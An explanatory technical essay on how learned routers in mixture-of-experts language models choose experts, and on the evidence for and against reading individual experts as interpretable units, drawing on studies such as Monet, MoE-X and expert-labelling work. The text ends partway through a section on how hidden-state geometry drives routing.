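# The learned router in expert-based explanations of mixture-of-experts language models

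## What does a router do, and what is claimed when an expert is named as the explanation?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and sends each token through only a small part of its network. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, which represents each token as a vector of numbers and updates those vectors layer by layer until the last layer yields probabilities for the next token. An ordinary "dense" transformer has one feed-forward network in each layer, and every token goes through it. An MoE layer has many such networks, called experts, and a learned function, the router, picks a few of them for each token.

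This design saves computation because a model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) gave the layer its modern form, with up to thousands of experts inside a pre-transformer language model and as many as 137 billion parameters. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with eight experts per layer. It uses two of them per token, so each token uses 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. Newer models divide each layer into more experts than Mixtral does. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, OLMoE-1B-7B uses 8 of 64, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32.

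Anyone with access to the model can also list which experts ran for each token at each layer. Some researchers use this list to explain the model's behaviour, saying for example that it closed a bracket because the expert for closing brackets was active. How much such a statement explains depends at least as much on the router that picked the experts as on the experts themselves.

### One layer, step by step

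Take one token at one layer. Its hidden state $h$ is the vector that represents it at that point, 4,096 numbers long in Mixtral. In most current models the router is a single matrix $R$ with one row per expert, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives every expert a score:

$$s = Rh$$

Each score is the dot product of $h$ with that expert's row, so it is high when the hidden state points in roughly the direction of the row. Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. These form the expert set $S$, and the model runs only those. A softmax turns their scores into routing weights, which are positive and add up to one:

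$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute, where $E_i(h)$ stands for the output of expert $i$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

The model adds $y$ to the token's hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer. Each later layer therefore receives a running total of all earlier layers' outputs, which researchers call the residual stream.

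Consider a layer with four experts, top-2 routing and a hidden state of three numbers, $h = (2, 1, 0)$.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| B | (0.5, 0.9, 0) | 1.90 | 0.25 |
| C | (0.4, 1.08, 0) | 1.88 | not selected |
| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.00 | not selected |

B's score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90. The exponentials of 3.00 and 1.90 are about 20.1 and 6.7, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The output is $0.75\,E_A(h) + 0.25\,E_B(h)$. C scores 0.02 less than B, so it is not selected and contributes nothing. If the second number in $h$ were 1.2 instead of 1, C would score 2.10 and B 2.08, and C would run in B's place. The set of selected experts can therefore change abruptly even though the scores change smoothly with the hidden state.

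Mixtral applies the softmax only to the selected scores, as above. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a layer that applies the softmax to the scores of all experts and then makes the selection. In the example, this gives A and B weights of 0.60 and 0.20, which keep the three-to-one ratio but sum to 0.80 instead of 1. Some models replace the softmax with another function, and some add shared experts that process every token regardless of the router. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for instance, has two shared experts in addition to the six that its router selects from 64.

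### What the router learns from

The rows of $R$ are learned, and nobody specifies which expert should handle chemistry. Shazeer and colleagues trained the router by back-propagation together with the rest of the network, which is still the usual method. The main training signal is the language-modelling loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out what this loss can teach a router. Write $\ell$ for the loss on one token. For a selected expert $j$, with the expert set held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is

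$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = g_j \, \nabla_y \ell \cdot \big(E_j(h) - y\big)$$

and for every expert outside the set it is zero. The bracket is the difference between B's output, say, and the mixture the layer produced. If the loss would fall when the mixture moved towards B's output, the training step raises B's score. For C there is no such term, because the model never computed C's output. C may have been the better choice for this token, and the loss carries no information about it.

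Yoon and colleagues then measured how good the router's choices are. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems, and at the last MoE layer they compared the router's expert set for each token with 32 other sets of the same size. On 78.7% of tokens the choice hardly mattered, because every set gave the right next token a probability near one. On the 6.9% of tokens where the alternatives did worst on average, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time. It ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for a random ordering. The best alternative raised the probability of the right token from 40.2% to 60.6%, though this overstates the gap because the best alternative was picked after the fact. The ranking alone is reason not to infer, from the router's selection of B, that B was the most useful expert for the token.

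The second training signal concerns even use. Shazeer and colleagues observed that a router left to itself tends to settle on the same few experts. Experts that receive more tokens learn faster, so the router favours them more, and the rest of the network goes to waste. The usual remedy is load balancing, an extra penalty for uneven use. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, give a common form:

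$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 when four experts share the tokens and the probability equally, and 1 when one expert gets all of both. Zhang and colleagues note that the penalty can work against specialisation. If half of a batch is legal text, an expert that took all of it would be overloaded, and the penalty pushes some of it to other experts.

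Neither signal includes topics, tasks or any other category a person would use to label an expert. Training could still produce interpretable experts as a by-product, but whether it does is an empirical question. In one experiment in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), models trained on prediction alone, or on prediction with load balancing, spread each task over many experts. Adding a loss term that ties tasks to experts sent most of each task to one expert and left accuracy about the same. The standard objectives therefore did not produce a clear division of labour, even though one was possible without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The tasks in that experiment had known boundaries, which ordinary text lacks, so the result is only weak evidence about how mixed the experts in a large language model must be.

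### The hope for readable experts

Researchers have hoped that experts would be interpretable for about as long as the architecture has existed. In *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), Fedus, Dean and Zoph argue that one can read a short list of integers identifying the experts that ran, instead of interpreting what may be trillions of parameters. Their examples include an expert that received the article "a", another that received synonyms of speed, and others for punctuation, numbers and proper names. They cautioned that the patterns were clearer in the encoder, which reads the input, than in the decoder, which writes the output, and that lists of words miss any information a hidden state contains from the surrounding text.

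Results from Mixtral weakened the hope that experts specialise by topic. Jiang and colleagues compared its expert use on different kinds of document at the first, middle and last layers and found no obvious pattern by topic. Mixtral used the experts in very similar proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and in slightly different proportions only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. The regularity they did find looked syntactic, with indentation in code always going to the same experts, especially at the first and last layers. Mixtral may be an unusual case, however. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think its weak specialisation probably comes from "sparse upcycling", which means building an MoE model from a dense one, and they point to other models whose expert use does differ by domain.

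Researchers have since disagreed about how to interpret experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that an expert can be read as a unit with a narrow job, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Wang and colleagues claim that routing reflects the geometry of the hidden states and is no easier to understand than that geometry. Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert serves many unrelated fine-grained features, a hypothesis they call superposed specialisation.

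### "Expert B fired, so the model did X"

These positions are partly about different things, so it helps to ask what someone is claiming when they name expert B as the explanation of a behaviour.

An explanation that names an expert needs to say why the router picked it. If the router picked expert B over expert C because B scored 1.90 and C scored 1.88, those scores are in one sense a complete and exact answer. But they come from arithmetic on the coordinates of the hidden state, and that arithmetic informs a person only if the coordinates mean something. In a real hidden state of several thousand numbers, they usually do not. An explanation in words would have a form like "the router picks B for tokens inside a chemical formula". Because B ran only by outscoring C, a description of the tokens that suit B is incomplete without some idea of when C suits them better.

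Explaining a model's behavior by naming an expert also requires an account of what the expert computes. A list of the texts routed to an expert doesn't show what it does with them. An expert that mostly receives chemistry might supply chemical facts, or it might handle subscripts. Herbst and colleagues point out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to act, since its output can be close to zero. They therefore look for tokens on which an expert has a large effect, rather than relying on the routing weight alone. Some labels describe when an expert runs and others describe what it does, and people easily confuse the two.

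The claim that B produced X is also a claim about B's contribution to a larger sum. The layer added B's output, weighted by one quarter, to A's, weighted by three quarters, and the result was added to the outputs of the attention mechanism and the other layers. The weights alone do not show which expert mattered more. If B's output vector is four times as long as A's, B adds a vector of length 1 for every 0.75 that A adds. The two vectors may also point in opposite directions and partly cancel, or B's output may have an effect only in combination with A's.

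The label also has to be stable if people are to use it on a later version of the model, because further training can change the router, the hidden states and the experts. In the example, raising the middle number in C's row from 1.08 to 1.11 lifts C's score to 1.91, and the token that used to reach B now reaches C. "B handles this" is then false, even though nothing inside B has changed. Training can also change what B does with its tokens while the router keeps sending it the same ones.

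An explanation can do well on one of these counts and badly on the others. For example, a label can predict almost perfectly when the router selects B, even if B's output had no effect on the answer.

### Predicting, describing, explaining

Statisticians have long faced a similar confusion. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) separates three aims that often share the same tools. A descriptive model summarises data compactly. A predictive model forecasts new cases and can use any association that improves the forecast. An explanatory model is used to test a causal claim. Success at one aim does not guarantee success at another, and Shmueli shows that a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

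For experts, "B receives mostly chemistry" is a description, and "given this sentence, the router will select B" is a prediction. A table of words that often reach B might predict well, even though the router contains no such table and reads only hidden states. "The answer contained the formula because of B" is a causal claim, which an accurate description or prediction does not establish.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence in a compatible way, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Applied to expert B, a claim on the lowest rung, association, is that B is active more often when the model refuses. A claim on the next rung, intervention, is that disabling B lowers the rate of refusal across a set of prompts. A claim on the top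 rung, the counterfactual, is that the model would have complied with this particular prompt without B. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above.

"Expert B fired, so the model did X" is a counterfactual claim about a single case, which puts it on the top rung of the causal ladder. The evidence for it often comes from the bottom rung, association. Joshi and colleagues place automatically written descriptions there, because testing whether a description predicts activity on new text does not test the component's causal role. With a neural network, unlike a patient or an economy, a researcher can run the same prompt again with B disabled. This shows whether the model still does X on that prompt when B is disabled in that particular way, but it does not show that B is the general mechanism behind X.

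### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even wording an account of B is hard, because the units of a network rarely match human concepts one to one. A single neuron may respond to Korean text, legal citations and the colour red. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic. Both terms also apply to whole experts.

The standard explanation for this is superposition. The space of vectors with 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use one of these for each concept, with a little interference between them. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

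A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. It learns to rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. The SAEs that Lasy and colleagues used on gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active on a given token. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names it.

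The names should be read with some caution. An SAE learns one sparse way to rewrite the hidden states, and Joshi and colleagues stress that it is not guaranteed to be the only one or the one the model uses. They also cite results in which automatic descriptions scored well on random structure.

### Probes, F1, Jaccard overlap and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to detect some property, such as whether a token is a verb. If it succeeds, the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but the model may not use it. Herbst and colleagues use sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons. When one neuron is enough to detect a concept, they take that as a sign that the neuron is close to monosemantic.

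To score a label for an expert, researchers usually ask how well someone who has only the label can tell when the expert is active. Precision is the share of "active" guesses that are right, recall is the share of truly active cases that the guesser catches, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 depends heavily on the share of test cases that are positive. Always guessing "active" gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share. Lasy and colleagues note that this strategy scores 0.67 on a balanced test, where half the cases are positive, and 0.26 when 15% are positive. A label that catches 80% of the active cases and wrongly flags 20% of the inactive ones has an F1 of 0.80 on the balanced test and about 0.55 on the other. In gpt-oss-20b an average expert processes 4/32 of the tokens, or 12.5%, so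 a balanced test makes the task easier than it is in ordinary text.

Jaccard overlap is the number of experts two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} share one expert out of three, so their overlap is 0.33, even though half of each set is the same. This measure also needs a baseline. Two random pairs drawn from four experts overlap by 0.39 on average, and two random sets of 8 drawn from 128 overlap by only about 0.03. An overlap of 0.33 would therefore be below chance in the toy layer but far above chance in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

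Ablation means disabling a component and watching what changes. It is an intervention, so it can support causal claims that probes and labels cannot, but "disabling B" is ambiguous in an MoE layer. An experimenter can set B's output to zero and leave the rest alone, which leaves $0.75\,E_A(h)$. They can also rescale the remaining weight to one, which gives $E_A(h)$. Or they can exclude B before the router selects experts, so that C is selected instead, with a weight of about 0.25. This last edit compares B with C, so if the model's behaviour stays the same, B may have been irrelevant, or C may have the same effect.

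## What is the strongest evidence that an expert can be read as a unit?

The case for reading an expert as a unit starts with the router, which sends each expert only some of the tokens. In a dense network, the same neurons have to handle every concept in the training text. If the tokens sent to an expert have something in common, the expert can have a narrower function than a dense network, and a person may be able to describe that function in a sentence. Some researchers have designed new kinds of MoE layer to try to strengthen this effect, but the most extensive evidence comes from studies of models that developers trained for performance alone.

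### Monet's 262,144 experts per layer

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, argue that ordinary MoE models have too few experts, so that each expert has to cover unrelated concepts. Their own model, Monet, has 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two interchangeable halves. A layer stores 512 lower halves $U_i$, which read the hidden state, and 512 upper halves $V_j$, which write the output. Any lower half can combine with any upper half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts of the form

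$$E_{ij}(h) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function of each neuron's input, and the formula omits some constant terms. The number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts, so quadrupling the experts only doubles the number of halves. At 262,144 experts, the layer stores 1/512 as many expert parameters as separate networks of the same size would.

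In Monet, one router scores the lower halves of experts and another scores the upper halves. The routing weight of expert $(i, j)$ is the product of its two halves' weights. Training includes a penalty that shrinks as each router puts more of its weight on a single half. This penalty directly pushes Monet towards decisive routing, and the standard training objectives for MoE models don't include it.

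The design slightly lowers performance. The best 4.1-billion-parameter Monet model averaged 0.511 over eight benchmarks, against 0.520 for a 3.8-billion-parameter dense model with the same training. Park and colleagues contrast this with the drop from adding SAEs to a finished model. The score of Gemma 2 2B, a dense model from Google, fell from 0.571 to 0.473 when SAE reconstructions replaced its feed-forward outputs, and to 0.337 when they replaced its hidden states.

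Park and colleagues show what individual experts do by listing the tokens that get an expert's highest routing scores. They label expert 147,040 of one model "Chemical Compounds". Its top tokens include the O in HClO, with a score of 81%, the SO in SO2 and the l in CCl4. The list also includes the F in two passages about "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which appear to name product recipes, not molecules. A label that described formula notation without mentioning chemistry would fit the list about as well. The examples are also a selection, so they show that Monet has some fairly coherent experts but not how common they are.

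The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they intervene on the model. Park and colleagues switched off the experts associated with a subject area, a programming language or toxic output, and report that the model's general performance did not suffer. Because they switched off groups of experts, the result suggests that Monet stores different kinds of knowledge in separable groups, which is useful for anyone who wants to delete one kind. It is weaker evidence that a single expert has a readable function. Each expert in Monet also combines a lower and an upper half, and shares each half with 511 other experts.

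### MoE-X and the trouble with ordinary routing

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from neurons. They argue that a network is easier to interpret when it has many neurons and few are active at once, since concepts then have less need to share. An MoE layer already has this shape to some extent. Let $z_i$ be the list of neuron activations inside expert $i$, $W_i$ the matrix that turns them into the expert's output, and $g_i$ the routing weight, which is zero for an expert that the router did not pick. The layer's output is then

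$$y = \sum_i g_i W_i z_i = \big[\,W_1 \;\cdots\; W_N\,\big] \begin{bmatrix} g_1 z_1 \\ \vdots \\ g_N z_N \end{bmatrix}$$

This is one very wide feed-forward network in which whole blocks of neurons are zero for any given token.

Yang and colleagues see two defects in ordinary MoE models, although they consider the architecture a natural fit for interpretability. Most neurons inside a selected expert are active, so they can still be polysemantic. Developers also train the router purely for performance, which leaves its decisions "often misaligned with the goals of interpretability". The router's selection of an expert therefore doesn't by itself show that the expert has a readable role.

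MoE-X changes both the experts and the router. Its experts use the ReLU function, which turns every negative activation into exactly zero. Its router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate for the token and picks the experts with the fewest. Routing is meant to avoid running every expert, so the router makes this estimate by treating each expert's input weights as draws from a normal distribution. From the weights' averages and spreads, it computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the neurons' inputs. It then estimates the active share as $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the probability that a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive. The router's rule fits in a sentence, but a reader can't tell from it which texts an expert will get, because it doesn't refer to topics or grammatical roles.

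Yang and colleagues trained small models on chess games written out as text. Because the true board position is known, they could check whether neurons tracked it, using 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". The coverage score is the F1 score of the best single neuron for each property, averaged over all properties. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

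| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet (the higher-scoring of two variants) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary MoE, 2 of 8 experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| The same with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| The same with ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary MoE model already has a better reconstruction score than the dense one. Nearly all of MoE-X's further gain comes from ReLU, and the new router adds about 0.01. Part of MoE-X's lead over the dense model also depends on starting from a trained dense model. When Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model with extra training.

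In the chess test, Monet's neurons did worse than the dense model's. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet's experts share halves, which ties their routing weights together and keeps them from working independently. The chess result does not refute findings about subject knowledge in English text. But two research groups with the same aim disagree about whether the same architecture is interpretable, which shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how interpretability is measured.

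The small version of MoE-X predicted ordinary text better than a small GPT-2 and slightly worse than a standard MoE model on most of the test sets. A language model could label MoE-X's neurons about as reliably as the features of an SAE trained on GPT-2. These labels describe individual neurons, and some experts contain a strange assortment of neurons. Expert 6 has one for capitals at the start of acronyms, one for apostrophes in contractions and one for parentheses around numbers or letters. Each neuron is easy to describe, but it's hard to see what single job the expert has.

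### Why routing might reduce superposition

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studied the mechanism in toy models small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, a model had to compress 100 independent artificial features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. The dense version could use all 20 numbers for every input. The MoE versions divided the 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used a fifth or a quarter of the experts for each input.

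The next measurement was the number of features each model represented per available dimension, where a value above one means superposition. The dense model had the highest value, and the value fell as the number of experts rose. It fell because a feature interferes only with features in the same expert, so dividing the features among experts leaves fewer to interfere with each other. Superposition is a useful form of compression, and the MoE models, which had less of it, rebuilt their input less accurately than the dense model at every setting, although the gap narrowed as experts were added.

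Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" here to mean less superposition, which is not its usual sense. Features at right angles to one another can still be spread over several neurons, which would make those neurons polysemantic in the usual sense.

In another experiment, they set the router's starting values so that particular features went to particular experts. After training, an expert tended to represent the most important of its starting features cleanly and to leave the others mixed or absent. So in this setting, the router's early allocation largely determined which features each expert represented cleanly. With random starting values, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, and when all features were equally important, experts kept all of them in superposition. These models reconstruct artificial inputs rather than predict text, and most of the experiments activate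 one expert at a time, so the results make the mechanism plausible but don't show how strong it is in a language model.

### Clearer neurons in ordinary models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the effect in models not designed for interpretability. They compared six MoE models, including Mixtral, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with six dense models on 58 concepts. The concepts were parts of speech, LaTeX structures such as subscripts, code elements such as loops and comments, and surface properties such as capital letters.

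For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. Within each expert, or each dense feed-forward network, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between the two halves. They kept the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 64, trained a simple classifier on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest. Each concept's reported score comes from the best layer and, in an MoE model, the best expert.

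In MoE models, one neuron was often enough for a near-perfect F1, which suggests that it is close to monosemantic. Dense models did much worse with one neuron and recovered as $k$ grew. The MoE advantage held for all four kinds of concept when Herbst and colleagues matched models by active parameters per token. To check whether the advantage comes merely from having more parameters in total, they compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about seven billion parameters and uses about one billion per token, with OLMo-7B, a dense model of the same family that uses all seven billion. OLMoE-1B-7B did better, which they take as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than capacity. Neurons were also clearer with sparser routing. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth.

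### How much of the clarity belongs to the router

The classifiers for MoE models used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert being studied. Herbst and colleagues balanced each concept's tokens before this filter, which can upset the balance. Suppose an expert receives 400 determiners (words like "the" and "this") and 40 other tokens. A classifier that ignores the neurons and always answers "determiner" has a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. That score reflects the router's selection of tokens but would be attributed to the neuron. A useful baseline would be the score a classifier can reach using only the router's choice of this expert.

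Picking the best expert gives OLMoE another advantage over OLMo-7B. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so at $k = 1$ the procedure tries 1,024 candidate neurons for each concept, one from each expert. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so the procedure tries only 32. The same problem affects the trend with sparsity. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Mixtral has 256. If each model spread the 5,000 tokens evenly, an expert would have about 78 test tokens in Qwen3 and about 312 in Mixtral. Sparser routing thus comes with more candidates and smaller tests, both of which raise the best score expected by chance.

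This probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The chess experiment avoids the filter by scoring all positions and counting an unselected expert's neurons as zero. The ordinary MoE model still had higher coverage than the dense one there (0.424 versus 0.356), though it also had four times as many neurons to select from. MoE neurons are probably somewhat clearer, but the near-perfect scores overstate the difference.

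Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router "has already acted as an initial coarse filter" and say that they want to measure the representation inside the expert's own territory. A good reason to accept this restriction is that an expert never processes the tokens that the router doesn't send it, so what its neurons would do with them has no effect on the model's behaviour. Herbst and colleagues also say that they pick the best layer to find the upper bound for both kinds of model. They call the combination of clearer neurons and a router that supplies related tokens "modular monosemanticity".

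On this account, the router is part of what makes the expert readable. A neuron that detects determiners does so only on tokens the router sends to its expert, and nobody has yet described in words which tokens those are. The claim that these tokens are related comes from earlier studies of routing, and the probes do not test it. Inferring a clear expert from clear neurons depends on that claim. As expert 6 of MoE-X illustrates, an expert whose neurons each detect a single concept can still lack a single function unless something keeps those concepts related.

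### From a neuron to a sentence about the whole expert

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts, covering every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu. They took two million tokens of text in snippets of 32 and ranked the snippets for each expert by the size of the update it writes to the hidden state:

$$\text{score}(\text{snippet}, i) = \max_{h \,\in\, \text{snippet}} \; g_i \,\lVert E_i(h) \rVert$$

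The score multiplies the routing weight by the length of the expert's output vector and takes the largest value in the snippet.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, wrote a one-sentence label for the expert based on 20 of its 40 highest-scoring snippets and a rough list of the words that the expert's output made more likely at its peaks. The list comes from multiplying that output by the fixed matrix that a transformer uses to turn its last hidden state into word scores. The same kind of model then judged the label on ten of the remaining top snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the layer.

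Most experts scored above 0.8 in F1, and those of Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. A judge who always said yes would get 0.67 on this balanced test, so the labels carry real information. Each label and its positive test cases come from the 40 snippets on which the expert acts most strongly, about 0.06% of the 62,500 snippets in the two-million-token sample. A high score therefore means that these snippets share a theme that the other experts' texts lack. It doesn't show what the expert does on the remaining text, and labels of this kind score lower under a different test.

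### Predicting an expert from its label

The attribution test in the same study is the best evidence for the labels, because it uses them to make predictions about new sentences. Gemini used each label to write sentences with a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room". Herbst and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and tested 30 randomly chosen experts in three layers of OLMoE with 20 sentences each.

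For each sentence, the researchers ranked every expert in the layer by how much it contributed directly to the target word's score. The labelled expert was usually among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select the labelled expert in 80% of cases.

OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and contributes a positive amount is automatically in the top eight. Ranking first is therefore the more informative result. An average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens, so an absence rate of 80% on unrelated sentences is unremarkable. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert on sentences written from its label, when it would select an average expert on one token in eight. The short label described the conditions for selecting the expert well enough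 for someone to write new sentences that met them.

Herbst and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the test captures the "true causal mechanics" of the model. The calculation divides up the output of a normal run, and nobody disabled the expert to see whether "room" became less likely. It also counts only the direct path from the expert to the output, so it omits any influence that an expert in layer 4 of 16, for example, has on later experts and attention layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously advise readers to treat labels as tentative summaries and to check them with counterfactual tests, including ablation. Researchers have run such ablations on ordinary MoE models, and the results vary by model and method.

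### Labels that failed and a label that passed

In an appendix, Herbst and colleagues examine five experts whose labels scored badly. Most of the labels were too narrow. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE was labeled as predicting "achievement and overcoming verbs" because words like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in its snippets, but it predicted verbs of all sorts after words such as "can" and "to". The judge rejected nine of the ten positive cases, including "pull" and "call", and the label's F1 was 0.18. An expert in ERNIE responded to explanations and statements of importance, but its label required "this" or "that" as the subject because 12 of the 20 snippets happened to have one. That label's F1 was also 0.18.

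These cases are failures of the labelling model and don't show that the experts were incoherent. Herbst and colleagues offer a diagnosis for each one, usually with a wider description that seems to fit better. But they arrived at these descriptions after seeing what the first label had missed, and they give no scores for them.

An expert in layer 11 of OLMoE is harder to classify. Its label was that it completes common abbreviations, and 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.". But it also fired on "An" before "swers", "j" before "ungle", the letter of a disk drive before a colon, and the start of a web address. The expert may complete strings whose beginning makes the rest predictable, or it may serve several unrelated patterns that this description is broad enough to cover. The examples alone do not show which reading is right.

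A label can score well and still misdescribe what an expert does. Expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE was labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 of 0.88. When Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the expert responded to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and promoted fragments with similar spelling. They concluded that it detects patterns of letters, not meanings. The label still sorted the test snippets well because such fragments are common in transliterated names.

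### Fine-grained tasks

Herbst and colleagues use their labels to settle an older argument about whether experts specialise in broad domains or in kinds of token. They think both views are incomplete and that an expert typically performs a narrow task. Their examples include an expert in layer 1 that continues chemical suffixes like "-amine", one in ERNIE that continues phrases after "and" or "or", and one in the last layer of OLMoE that closes brackets in LaTeX. They also found some experts that look like domain specialists, such as one for patents and legal citations.

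To check this without labels, they grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones. They then measured how much each expert's mix of clusters differed from the average for its layer, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They did this separately for the tokens the router sent to the expert and the words the expert promoted.

| Expert in OLMoE | Tokens received: 10 clusters | Tokens received: 5,000 clusters | Words promoted: 10 clusters | Words promoted: 5,000 clusters |
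|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Name fragments (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In late layers, the scores for promoted words were much higher with fine clusters than with broad ones. Herbst and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the experts perform narrow tasks. Some of the rise comes from the measure itself, since merging categories can never increase this kind of difference. The size of the rise is still informative, and it is much larger for the bracket expert than for the expert on name fragments.

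The bracket expert and the games expert, in the first two rows, receive nearly the usual mix of tokens for their layers. The games expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", and it acts most strongly just before gaming terms. The router must pick it there largely because of the surrounding text, so a list of the words it receives would not show why it was picked.

Herbst and colleagues find it remarkable that an entire expert is dedicated to role-playing games. But an average expert in OLMoE processes one token in eight, and far less than an eighth of ordinary text is about games. Even if this expert is used a tenth as often as average, most of its tokens probably come from other text. It may barely change those tokens, in which case ranking snippets by the size of the update is the right way to find its main function. Or it may make other, smaller changes to them, which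 a label based on its 40 strongest snippets would not cover.

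## What in the hidden state decides which expert is chosen?

A router is small, and its arithmetic is fully known. In gpt-oss-20b, each layer's router matrix has 32 rows of 2,880 numbers, which anyone can download and inspect. The rule for any single choice is also exact. In the four-expert example, subtracting C's row from B's gives (0.1, −0.18, 0). B outscores C when this difference has a positive dot product with the hidden state $h$, which means the first number in $h$ must be more than 1.8 times the second. In $h = (2, 1, 0)$, the first number is twice the second, so B runs.

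But people can learn something from such a rule only if the coordinates mean something, and in a real hidden state they usually don't. To explain the choice, we therefore need to find out which properties of the hidden state change the scores and what those properties correspond to in the text.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues start from a property of linear maps, which is that a small change in the input can only produce a limited change in the output. For two tokens with hidden states $h$ and $h'$, they prove that

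$$\lVert Rh - Rh' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\,\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi (h - h') \rVert \;+\; \lVert R\,(I - \Pi)(h - h') \rVert$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps the directions in which the hidden states of a sample are largest, and $I - \Pi$ keeps the rest. The factor $\lVert R\,\Pi \rVert$ is the most the router can stretch a vector lying in the directions $\Pi$ keeps. If two hidden states are close in those directions and the leftover term is small, their scores must also be close.

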